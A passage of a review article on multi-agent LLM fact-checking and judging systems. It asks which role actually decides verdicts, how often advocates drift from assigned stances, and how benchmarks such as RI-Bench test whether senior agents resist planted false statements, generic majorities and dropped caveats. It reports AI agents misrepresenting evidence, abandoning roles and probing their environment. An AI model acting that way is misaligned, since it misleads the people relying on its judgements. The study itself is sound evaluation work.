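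The Tribunal gets fewer verdicts right than the judge because it often abstains. It abstained on 132 claims, and the judge was right on 63 of them. When it did decide, 78% of its 166 certificates were correct, compared with 75% of the judge's 203 decided verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried five other assignments of models to roles, and the share of correct certificates stayed between 77% and 81%. The Tribunal rarely returns "conflicting", because that verdict requires admitted findings on both sides. Only two of the study's 958 certificates were "conflicting", which in practice limits a Tribunal working alone to about 255 correct verdicts out of 300.

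When the 9B Tribunal replaced the judge's verdict, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones. Before the run, Pavlíček and colleagues had set a limit of two overturned verdicts for every hundred the judge had right. Every assignment of models exceeded that limit, with rates between 3.8 and 5.1. The Tribunal gained three points, about as much as the vote did with a similar number of tokens, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer the roles to plain repetition. Certificates helped a 27B judge more, by up to 10 points, but only because that judge declined to decide so often. With the best set of certificates, it gave 186 correct verdicts, as many as the 9B judge gives alone.

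They then repeated the test without the annotated evidence, leaving only items written for other claims. A cautious procedure should decide few claims in this condition. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal 38, a difference well within the uncertainty. One of the Tribunal's certificates concerned the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An item in the packet, about an unrelated news story, attributed a statement to "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted it as a refutation, the Auditor agreed, and the code certified the claim as refuted. The quotation was genuine, but no check in the procedure could establish that it was about something else.

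Depending on the procedure, between 63% and 81% of these decisions matched the reference verdict. Some of the leftover passages were relevant to the claims, and models can also answer from memory. Still, requiring a genuine quotation did not stop the 9B Tribunal from deciding without proper evidence. A 27B Auditor cut the number of certificates from 38 to 25.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran each arrangement once, on a single dataset. They also developed the prompts with the 9B model, which may favour it over the larger ones.

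### Where the power to decide went

No agent in the Tribunal announces a verdict. One can test whether any agent nevertheless controls it by changing the model behind each role. When two of the Tribunals that Pavlíček and colleagues built had the same Auditor, they reached the same verdict or both abstained on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models made the proposals. When they had the same proposers but Auditors of different sizes, the figure fell to between 72% and 75%. One hearing used a Challenger model that was right on only 99 claims as a single judge, with no visible harm.

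The Auditor model's own tendencies also affected the results. Given findings from the same 9B proposers, the procedure admitted 106 supporting findings with the 9B Auditor and only 68 with the 27B Auditor. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the jail sentence without naming them. The 9B Auditor accepted this as support, while the larger Auditors did not, and their hearings ended in abstention. The models had split the same way on this claim when acting as single judges.

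Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the Tribunal is close to a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. They had not predicted this before the run and call the finding exploratory. But it fits the design, since the proposers can only submit quotations and the verdict depends on how the Auditor reads them.

The people who write the rules also have power over the verdict. The verdict rule does not weigh findings, so ten supporting findings and one refutation give the same result as one of each. Whoever wrote it decided how much a single objection should count before any claim arrived. The admission rules contain more such choices. In every assignment of models, they blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings even though the Auditor agreed with the proposer. For example, one claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the figures in three passages were between 8.2% and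 10.9%. Three of the single judges, the 9B, the 27B and a 31B model from another family called Gemma, rejected the claim. All six Tribunals abstained because the rule on numerical comparisons requires a time period and the claim had none.

A defender of the Tribunal can reply that the Auditor's power is narrower than a judge's. The Auditor cannot introduce evidence, and it cannot create or reverse a finding. If no agent has proposed a refutation, an Auditor that favors a "refuted" verdict can at most force an abstention, because a decided verdict requires both a proposer and the Auditor.

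The reply holds only if the proposers have not already supplied the findings the Auditor needs. When honest proposers submit findings on both sides, as they did in the taxi example, the Auditor can produce any of the four outcomes by choosing which findings to accept. Hiding the proposed relation does little to stop an Auditor from steering the result, because it can usually infer the relation from the quotation. For example, a proposer would not submit "Licensed taxis may enter the lanes after 8 p.m." as evidence that taxis are banned.

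The other part of the reply is that the use of this power is recorded. Anyone who doubts a certificate can look up the quotation, the Auditor's reading of it and the rule that applied. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the Kenyan abstention to one line of the rules this way, and a designer can now change that line. A vote of five leaves no comparable record. However, a certificate records only why the procedure permitted a verdict, and its reasoning can be bad even when the verdict is right. In an earlier trial with 100 claims, certificates corrected three of the judge's mistakes, but the team read those three certificates and found that two relied on unsound reasoning. No independent readers have yet assessed the findings from the study of 300 claims.

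### Which judgements code can settle

The Kenyan case is part of a wider problem with verdicts derived by rule. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Anthony Rhodes (2026) studies systems that check an agent's actions against regulations, such as a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can determine whether the firm met the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is *material* requires interpretation. Rhodes calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer, and treats every other condition as a matter of judgement.

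Much of what the Tribunal does in code is decidable in this sense, such as finding a quotation in a passage or counting *S* and *R*. It takes judgement to tell whether an evening exception contradicts a ban on taxis, so the Tribunal rightly gives that question to a model. A decidable test causes problems when it replaces a judgement. For example, it takes some judgement to tell whether two economic figures cover comparable periods, but the Tribunal's code only checks whether the period appears in the claim.

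*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a single judge, measured the errors that such tests cause. The code accepted a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the rest of the judge's reply backed it up, for instance with at least one passage that the judge had marked accordingly. Otherwise it changed the verdict to "not enough information". In one set of runs, the system returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the tests had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. On AVeriTeC claims, the tests lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

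Some of the verdicts were rightly overturned. On a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the judge's written reasoning concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict field contained "supported". The rule detected the contradiction but could not determine which part of the reply was correct, so the system abstained even though the judge's reasoning had refuted the claim.

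Models are unreliable at deciding which conditions to leave to code. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions into decidable ones and matters of judgement. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. No model was consistently cautious, either. GPT-4o wrongly called only 1% of the matters of judgement in the regulatory texts decidable, but 71% of those in the rules of a working credit agent.

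Errors in that direction are the dangerous ones, because the system then certifies something that nobody has assessed. The Tribunal's designers avoided the models' confusion by setting the boundary themselves in advance, but designers can misplace it too.

Rhodes's second point, which is directly relevant to the Tribunal, is that a check should not rely on what the agent itself has recorded. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The agent fills in the field that records whether consent was explicit, so a check that reads this field shows only that the agent's account is consistent with itself. Rhodes's system, COVER, accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write.

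By that standard, the Tribunal's search for quotations is sound, because the passages come from outside. Most of its other admission tests are unsound, because the Auditor itself writes the reading, the statement about scope and the confirmation that it checked the context. Code that checks whether the confirmation is "true" can establish only that the Auditor wrote "true".

COVER shows that a stricter standard leaves more calls to a judge. It first asks all four models whether a condition is decidable. It then has a model write the check, and tests whether the result changes when the facts change and stays the same when the record is only reworded. On 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, the unanimous vote alone would have replaced 56.2% of the calls to a judge, but it wrongly passed seven matters of judgement. The full procedure would have replaced only 27.4% of the calls, and it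 wrongly passed three, or 15% of the conditions it passed. Rhodes also found a check that passed every test while covering only one of the three clauses in its rule.

These results come from one author, who tested COVER on 36 invented records. A model produced the reference labels for the regulatory text, but the models agreed with each other just as poorly on 53 rules that a person had sorted blind. The four models are also fairly old, though a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, wrongly calling 92% of the judgement conditions in the credit agent's rules decidable.

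### A median of three scores

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Juergen Dietrich, 2026) describes TRUST, a system that grades the democratic quality of political statements from A to E without an auditor. A fact-checking model first searches for evidence and passes its report to three advocates, one told to be critical, one balanced and one charitable. In normal use, each advocate runs on a different company's model. Each advocate gives the statement three whole-number scores from −2 to +2, for its factual argument (Logos), its respect for opponents and social groups (Ethos) and its emotional appeal (Pathos).

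A supervisor made of ordinary code takes the median of the three scores for each quality. It then computes

*Q* = *w*₁ · median(Logos) + *w*₂ · median(Ethos) + *w*₃ · median(Pathos),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are fixed weights, and converts *Q* into a grade. If the first scores differ by more than a set threshold, each advocate sees the other two advocates' scores and reasoning and may revise its own.

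Using the median of three advocates' scores as the grade limits each advocate's influence. Whatever score one advocate gives, the median lies between the other two scores. If those two are equal, the remaining advocate cannot change the median, though it could still change an average. By the measure of Chen and colleagues, this is real separation because no agent can set the grade alone.

The balanced advocate can still change the median when the other two disagree. In one of Dietrich's runs, the statement was that a minimum wage of $20 an hour will reduce poverty without significant job losses. The critical advocate scored its factual argument −1 and the other two scored it 0, so the median was 0. After reading the others' comments, the balanced advocate lowered its score to −1. If the other advocates kept their scores, this revision moved the median to −1.

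TRUST's advocates each score the whole statement, so its supervisor counts votes, whereas the Tribunal's code works from findings on single pieces of evidence. Taking the median does not limit the influence of the fact-checking model, whose choice of evidence affects all three advocates. The median protects against one stray advocate only if the three take different positions. This is doubtful, because *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that the charitable advocate kept to its stance in just 10% of the classified texts.

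An earlier design paper, Dietrich's *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), describes a supervisor model whose prompt names the model behind each advocate. Dietrich worried that the supervisor might favour an advocate running on the same model as itself, and proposed deleting the names, but the supervisor could still guess them from the writing. Replacing the supervisor with a median avoids this problem because a median is calculated without using the models' identities. Dietrich has not measured whether a median gives better grades than a model supervisor, and leaves that comparison to future work.

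### An adjudicator that may not argue

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a debate system for questions without a settled answer. CHAL keeps a model as its judge but restricts what the model may do. Each debater has a philosophical outlook and a set of written claims, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The debaters challenge one another's claims and answer the challenges, and an adjudicator then decides each exchange. The adjudicator may not put forward arguments or hold a position of its own, and it does not see the debaters' assigned outlooks.

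The adjudicator scores both sides of an exchange for logic and for ethics, according to a system of logic and a system of ethics that the user has chosen. Call the challenger's scores *L*c and *E*c and the defender's *L*d and *E*d. With weights *w*L and *w*E that add up to 1, the difference between the two sides is

*D* = *w*L · (*L*c − *L*d) + *w*E · (*E*c − *E*d).

If *D* is at least a threshold τ, the challenge succeeds. If *D* is −τ or lower, the defence succeeds. Anything in between counts as unresolved. A defender who loses an exchange must weaken its position, and code limits every claim to the strength of the weakest thing it depends on. After the last round, the system returns each debater's revised position. The adjudicator produces findings, but neither it nor the system gives an overall answer to the question.

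Its findings depend heavily on the settings. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.9, and τ is 0.1. If only logic counts, *D* is 0.3 and the challenge succeeds. If logic has a weight of 0.7 and ethics 0.3, *D* is 0.03 and the exchange is unresolved. If only ethics counts, *D* is −0.6 and the defence succeeds.

Giovannelli and Kent observed such a reversal in whole debates. They had an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist argue about whether free will exists, ten times under each setting. The Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator used logic alone and when it weighed both logic and ethics. When the adjudicator used duty-based ethics alone, the Supernaturalist won with similar arguments. The experiment covered only one topic, with o4-mini in every role, but it shows that an adjudicator without personal loyalties can still decide the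 outcome, and that much of its power belongs to the user who picks its values. CHAL does put those values in a settings file, where other people can read and dispute them.

### A person who decides from the record

Reserving the verdict for a person makes it clear who is responsible, but it solves the problem of hidden deciders only if that person actually judges the case. Research on AI advice gives some reason to doubt that they will. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people repeatedly deferred to a system's output even when it was wrong. In some of them, adding an explanation made people defer more by making the output look more authoritative.

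Having several agents does not remove this tendency. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions in several tasks, including whether offenders would reoffend, before and after seeing the predictions of a panel of AI systems. When all three members of a panel agreed, people relied on them more in every task. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

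This matters for role systems because their records are full of agreement and disagreement. A reader who learns that the Advocate, the Challenger and the Auditor all read a passage the same way may count this as three separate opinions, although one model wrote all of them. A dispute between advocates may reduce the reader's trust in the system without helping them find out who is right.

Pavlíček and colleagues want people to use the Tribunal's record, but they cite two experiments that raise concerns about this aim. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and that passages retrieved from sources were the safer aid. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found that fact-checks written by a language model did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. Even an "unsure" answer affected what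 readers believed, so abstaining may also influence them.

Pavlíček and colleagues have not yet tested whether a certificate helps a person check a verdict. A good test would distinguish judging the verdict from deferring to it, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers a way to do this. In that study, human teams first answer a question by themselves, then see the answers of two AI agents and may switch. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which a team abandons a correct answer when at least one agent is wrong. Under-reliance is the share in which a team keeps a wrong answer although the right one appears somewhere in what the agents wrote.

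With a Tribunal, readers would first decide about the taxis from the leaflet and the traffic order, then see the certificate. If many of them noticed the evening exception but gave up their view because the certificate read "supported", the Auditor would be deciding for them. In everyday use, the system could guard against this by showing the quotations first and withholding its verdict until the person has committed to one. That would take more of the person's time, which is usually what the agents are meant to save.

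## Whether agents keep to their assigned roles

Code can stop an auditor from submitting a verdict, but it cannot make an advocate argue for its side or a judge use every answer on its list. Those parts of a role are set by instructions, so they depend on role fidelity, which is how closely an agent's output follows the stance or task its role assigns.

An agent can depart from its assigned role in three ways. Suppose a system instructs an advocate to defend the claim that taxis may not use the city's new bus lanes. The advocate drops its stance if it reads the traffic order and argues that the claim is false. It takes over another role's task if it defends the claim and then rules that the claim is true. An agent can also avoid an output that its role allows, which is easier to miss because it breaks no prohibition. For example, a judge that can answer "conflicting" may still pick "supported"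 or "refuted" whenever the evidence is mixed.

### Agents that slip into another role

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. One type is disobeying a role specification, which covers an agent that behaves like another one. In the current version of the paper, which draws on 1,642 recorded runs, this type makes up only 1.5% of failures. The shares of the 14 types add up to about 100%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of runs in which an agent left its role. The percentages have changed between revisions, and *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work in code, omits them for that reason. It includes a check on declared role boundaries, but there is little public evidence yet on how well it works.

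A rare failure can still hurt a system's performance. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, one agent ended a discussion without the agent that played the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues report that ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4% after they fixed this. The systems they studied had a common coordinator and a shared workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that serve different parties and keep information private. The failure it describes that most resembles role disobedience is agents probing their environment, which it classes among the failures that such boundaries make worse.

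Agents abandon their roles more often in long conversations than the 1.5% suggests. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents, most of them about transactions. In up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject, an agent abandoned its role and mirrored the other party. A buyer's agent, for example, might begin to write like the seller's. The rate was still 32.8% for advanced reasoning models, and more reasoning effort did not lower it. The problem appeared as conversations reached seven or more turns, and requiring structured responses at selected points cut the rate to 9%.

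The Tribunal should be less prone to echoing because its agents answer in a fixed format and the Challenger never sees the Advocate's reply. The longer form of D3, in which advocates argue over several rounds, is closer to the conditions that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied.

### Advocates that change sides

ChatDev's roles are jobs such as programmer and tester, which rarely require an agent to argue against the evidence, whereas an advocate often has to. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich measured how well advocates handle this in TRUST, the system that takes the median of three advocates' scores.

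The test used 30 English and 30 German political statements. Ten in each language concerned economic and social policy, ten concerned questions on which the research is divided, and ten were ideologically charged, such as the statement that cutting aid to countries not aligned with the US is a prudent use of taxpayers' money. Gemini 2.5 Flash fact-checked each statement five times, and Mistral Large merged the results, keeping any point that appeared in at least two of the five. Each advocate then assessed each statement five times with the fact-check in its prompt. Mistral Large classified each assessment as critical (meant to undermine the statement), balanced (neutral) or charitable (meant to legitimise it).

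To measure drift, Dietrich numbers the stances: −1 for critical, 0 for balanced and +1 for charitable. Let *a*ᵢ be the assigned stance of text *i*, *c*ᵢ the stance the classifier found, and *N* the number of texts. The expected drift distance is the average size of the gap,

EDD = (1/*N*) · Σ |*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

and the directional drift index keeps the sign,

DDI = (1/*N*) · Σ (*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ).

The table shows the results for the English statements with TRUST's standard prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the critical advocate, GPT-5.2 the balanced one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the charitable one.

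| Assigned role | Classified as critical | Classified as balanced | Classified as charitable | In role | EDD | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 120 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.24 | +0.24 |
| Balanced | 17 | 133 | 0 | 89% | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Charitable | 69 | 66 | 15 | 10% | 1.36 | −1.36 |

For the charitable advocate, 69 texts lie two steps from the assigned stance, 66 lie one step away and 15 are in role, so

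EDD = (69 × 2 + 66 × 1 + 15 × 0) / 150 = 204 / 150 = 1.36.

Every departure is towards the critical end, so the DDI is negative, at −1.36. A charitable advocate can drift only in that direction, and a critical one only in the opposite direction. For these two roles, the DDI is therefore the EDD with a plus or minus sign, and it adds information only for the balanced advocate.

Two instructions in Claude's prompt could conflict, so the 10% may not be plain disobedience. The prompt told Claude to give the benefit of the doubt, but it also said that "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence". An advocate that turned critical after a damaging fact-check was arguably following its instructions.

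Dietrich therefore revised the prompt to instruct the charitable advocate to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. With this prompt, Claude stayed in role in 39% of the English texts. Some of the increase may not be due to the new prompt, because the earlier figure comes from runs of the whole system and the later one from a test of the charitable advocate alone. Dietrich ran the same test with Mistral Large as the charitable advocate, and a separate one with Gemini as the critical advocate.

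The next table sorts the results by the advocate's own score for the statement's factual argument. Dietrich treats statements scored −1 as contradicted by the fact-check, those scored 0 as opinion or unverifiable, and those scored +1 as largely plausible.

| Advocate's score | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | no texts | 100% of 22 |
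| −1 | 0% of 75 | 31% of 32 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 58% of 55 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 95% of 57 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 | no texts | no texts | 0% of 22 |

Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its role whenever the two conflict. Gemini was supposed to criticize the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a claim with support in mainstream economics, but it defended the statement in two of five runs.

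Dietrich also sees an asymmetry like the one Karl Popper described in science, where a single counterexample can refute a theory but no number of confirmations can prove it. Dietrich's evidence is that at a score of −1 the charitable advocate never stayed in role, while the critical advocate did so in 78% of texts. But a score of −1 favours the critical advocate, so this compares a role the facts contradict with one they support. The proper comparison is between Claude, the charitable advocate, at −1 and Gemini, the critical advocate, at +1, and both stayed in role 0% of the time.

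### How much the test can show

The advocates themselves gave the scores in the second table, so the scores don't show that a fact-check caused an advocate to change sides. Claude may have formed one low opinion of a statement and expressed it in both the score and the text. The revised prompt asked for an honest factual score alongside a charitable reading, so the two could differ. Mistral produced that combination in 10 of 32 texts and Claude in none of 75.

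Changing the fact-checker tests the cause more directly. On the German statements, Perplexity's search model reported an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with Gemini's 1.3, and Claude's fidelity fell from 48% to 33%. On the English statements, Claude's fidelity rose from 39% to 45%, a difference that chance could explain. Mistral's fidelity did not change significantly in either language. The fact-check evidently affects fidelity in some conditions, but the evidence for a general law is inconsistent.

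Mistral stayed in role more often than Claude in both languages and with both fact-checkers. In the main English comparison, Mistral did so 67% of the time and Claude 39%. Mistral's departures were also milder, with 15 of its 144 texts turning critical, compared with 57 of Claude's 150, a count inferred from Dietrich's figures.

However, Mistral Large was also the classifier, so it graded its own texts as well as Claude's. Dietrich had chosen it because it was not one of TRUST's three standard advocates. There are no human labels to show whether Mistral is a more charitable advocate or only classifies its own texts as more charitable. The two models also scored the same statements differently, with Claude giving −1 more than twice as often. If Mistral had given each score as often as Claude did and kept its own fidelity at each score, its overall fidelity would have been about 54%. Adjusting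 for Mistral's more generous scores therefore removes nearly half of the 28-point gap.

The paper also has some numerical errors. Its introduction gives 67% as the classifier's accuracy for the charitable role, but the first results table gives 10%. The 67% is probably a slip, since it matches Mistral's result in the later test. For the same Claude test, one table lists 71 texts that scored −1 and another lists 75. Only 75 fits the overall figure of 39%.

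Each set of 150 texts comes from only 30 statements, with five runs per statement, and Dietrich found that some statements produced perfect fidelity while others produced the largest possible drift. The five runs on a statement are therefore not independent, but the significance tests treat them as if they were and so overstate how certain the differences are. The finding that a charitable instruction often fails to produce a charitable text probably holds, but human readers still need to check the exact rates and the ranking of the two models.

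### Refusing to defend a false claim

An advocate may be right to leave its role when the facts are against it. If it refuses to defend a falsehood, the judge has one fewer persuasive false argument to resist. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that no debater has to lie, and the Tribunal's prompt forbids proposers from inventing an opposing position. By those standards, Claude's refusals look like a safeguard.

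Dietrich's revised prompt, however, asked the advocate to admit contradictions and then explain what was still reasonable in the statement, which a person can do without lying for many mistaken views. Claude's refusals also don't seem to be purely a defence of truth. It stayed in role for 48% of the English texts on economic and social policy and 50% of those on disputed evidence, but only 18% of those on ideologically charged positions. Many statements in the last group mix facts with values, so a fact-check cannot settle them. Dietrich suggests that Claude may have strong views on such topics in American politics.

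Refusal also removes a protection against bad fact-checks. The charitable advocate has more reason than any other role to look for errors in a fact-check, and an advocate that always sides with the fact-check will not find them.

When an advocate abandons its role, the harm to the verdict depends on whether it becomes neutral or changes sides. Suppose TRUST's three advocates would score a statement −1, 0 and +1, with the +1 coming from the charitable advocate, so the median is 0. If the charitable advocate scores the statement 0 instead, the median stays at 0. If it joins the critic at −1, the median falls to −1. A reader then sees two seemingly independent judgements against the statement and can't tell from the score that one came from the agent instructed to defend it.

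A role profile could avoid much of this by giving the advocate a third option, which is to state that it finds no honest case to make. That would keep false arguments from the judge and show that one side went unrepresented. It would help only if models used the option when it applied, and judges often leave similar options unused.

### Judges that avoid "conflicting"

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, let judges choose among AVeriTeC's four verdicts and counted how often they gave a one-sided verdict ("supported" or "refuted") on claims the dataset labels as conflicting. The judges received the evidence human annotators had collected, so they had evidence for both sides.

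One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of 150 conflicting claims. Four newer models, each judging alone, gave them more often: Mistral Small 4 on 21.3%, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 30%, and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%.

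The prompt strongly encouraged these judges to answer "conflicting" instead. It listed four situations that call for that verdict, told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced these instructions with a bare description of the four verdicts, the newer judges gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. But according to Xu's paired figures, the fuller instructions also added between 2 and 15 wrong "conflicting" verdicts per hundred claims with one-sided evidence, although one passage in the paper describes this change as a reduction.

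The panel also gave one-sided verdicts on 6 of the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence (17%), close to its rate on conflicting claims. More searching might fix these errors by turning up the missing evidence, but it would not have helped with the mask claim, where no evidence was missing.

Xu then tested whether the judges had failed to notice the conflicts. In a fresh conversation, each model received the claim and the evidence again and had to say whether the evidence pointed both ways, with a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu excluded the other two models because they often missed conflicts they had reported as judges. The two remaining models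 could recognise most of these conflicts when asked, but the results don't show whether they considered them when reaching a verdict.

Making the judge list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding helped only partly. One-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence fell by 8 to 11 points for three of the four models, but not for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra improved largely by answering "conflicting" more often in general, and it wrongly gave that answer for 20% of claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. In 18 of the 27 one-sided verdicts it still gave on claims with conflicting evidence, it ruled against evidence it had just listed.

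These rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may not be reliable for this category. Xu, the sole author, planned a human audit but completed only a trial round of 20 claims. One reviewer thought three of them should keep the "conflicting" label and the other thought two should, but they did not choose any of the same claims. Some of what Xu counts as a judge's failure may therefore be a reasonable reading of the evidence.

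The panel's rule for combining votes caused many of its errors. Xu examined 27 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims. In 14, all three models agreed, but in the other 13, one model had declined to take a side and the majority outvoted it. A rule that returns "conflicting" whenever any member votes for it cut the rate of such verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

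Xu compared the rule that let one dissenting judge block the majority with adding a separate validator model. The validator split each claim into parts and marked any part with mixed evidence. If it marked any, code changed a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". The validator did no better than the rule. The rate again fell to 10.0%, while accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence dropped slightly further, to 65%.

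## Whether the other roles can sway a judging agent

A judge can keep to its role and still reach a wrong finding because of how the other agents present the case. Those agents are supposed to change the judge's mind with evidence, as a critic does by producing the police table. Manipulation means moving a judge by something other than the strength of the evidence.

The earlier example was the claim that new bus lanes cut a city's road accidents by 40 per cent, which the council report supports for one avenue only. An advocate might falsely state, for instance, that the report covers the whole city. It might appeal to the number of supporters, pointing out that three other agents accept the claim although none has added evidence. It might omit a caveat, quoting the fall from 50 accidents to 30 without mentioning that it happened on a single avenue. Or it might rely on persuasive style, for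 instance by writing at length and with great confidence.

Each of these needs a different defence. A judge can check a false statement against the source, and code can check some statements without relying on the judge. A designer can hide how many agents are on each side, much as the Tribunal hides who proposed a finding. An omitted caveat is harder to catch because every word the judge reads may be true. Style is even harder to defend against because every argument has to be written in some style.

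### How RI-Bench tests senior agents

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a benchmark that covers the first three of these weaknesses. RI stands for role integrity, which is how far a senior agent carries out its duties towards the material other agents give it. Scoring the final answer would not measure this, because a chair who counts votes and a chair who weighs arguments can reach the same decision. Xie and colleagues therefore prepared the junior agents' material in advance, so that they could alter it without changing the case.

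Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 runs. They could open, list and search the case files but not change them. Each model worked with two prompts, one that gave only its role and task and one that also listed its duties.

The peer-review setting uses 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The conference accepted 58 and rejected 60. An agent acting as area chair reads the paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommends a decision. A second agent, the program chair, reads the same files and the recommendation, then decides. A model wrote the reviews. Specific reviews discuss the paper's content, while generic ones could fit almost any paper. In the control version, three specific reviews favour the conference's actual decision and one generic review opposes it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews oppose the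 actual decision and one specific review favours it, and an agent fails if it follows the generic majority.

For the court setting, Xie and colleagues took 120 US Supreme Court cases and misstated one procedural fact in one side's arguments, most often what the lower court had decided. The case record stayed correct, so the judging agent could check the claim against it. The agent failed if its ruling repeated the error as fact.

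The parliamentary setting uses 120 inquiries by UK Parliament committees. For each inquiry, Xie and colleagues took one factual claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote it to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a single region. An agent acting as committee chair then wrote the report. The agent failed if it cited a claim but left out both of its limitations.

| Setting | Failure | Range across models, plain prompt | All models, plain prompt | All models, duties listed |
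|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Follows the generic majority | 20–71% | 48% | 28% |
| Court | Repeats the planted error | 0–7% | 3% | 3% |
| Parliament | Cites a claim without either limitation | 20–65% | 47% | 33% |

If *m*, *e* and *l* are a model's three failure rates, its overall score is

RI = [(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*) + (1 − *l*)] / 3.

With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score across the three settings, 0.86 (from 0.80, 0.98 and 0.80), and GLM-5.3 had the lowest, 0.55. GLM-5.3 ranks third of the eight models on a general index of capability, so a designer cannot assume that the most capable model will judge fairly. All eight models did well in court, and nearly all the differences between their averages come from the other two settings.

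### False statements and lost caveats

Across both prompts, the judges repeated the planted error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 81 of the 111.

The task made this error easy to avoid. The judge had to begin by stating the procedural history, including what the lower court had held, and about 90% of the planted errors concerned that holding or the procedure around it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have known some of the cases from training. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about errors in legal reasoning, or about facts that a judge has no particular reason to look up.

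With the plain prompt, 86% of the rulings gave the true fact without mentioning that counsel had misstated it, and only 9% named the error and rejected it. Listing the judge's duties raised that 9% to 25%, and raised Claude Opus 5's rate from 53% to 84%. In a role system, a silent correction protects the verdict but leaves no record of the advocate's false statement, so nobody learns to check that advocate more closely.

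Caveats were preserved much less well. A witness might report that costs fell by 12% in a survey of 40 firms in Wales, and the committee's report might then state only that costs fell by 12%. The witness has been honest, and the chair has dropped the limits on the claim without anyone encouraging it to. An advocate could exploit this by including the caveat and relying on the judge to drop it.

Listing the duties helped, but not for every model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B dropped both limitations in about 60% of its citations with either prompt. The chairs also cited more claims when they had the list, which could have changed the rate by itself, so Xie and colleagues separately examined the 723 claims that the same model cited under both prompts. For these claims, the loss rate fell from 46% to 33%.

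The absolute figures are uncertain. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled the rulings and reports, and three people then labelled a sample of them. The three people's estimates of how many cited claims had lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. Of 15 sampled court rulings that the model had marked as repeating the error, a majority of the human readers confirmed only 5. The comparison between court and Parliament probably holds, but 47% is not a reliable estimate of how often models lose caveats.

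### Following a majority

In the peer-review experiment, a chair may vote with the generic reviewers because they swayed it, or because it read the paper and disagreed with the conference's decision by itself. Xie and colleagues therefore measured a baseline by running the same models on the paper without reviews. A chair that ignored the reviews would side with the adversarial majority as often as it disagrees with the conference when it sees only the paper.

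| Model | Follows majority, plain prompt | Same decision from paper alone | Follows majority, duties listed | Same decision from paper alone |
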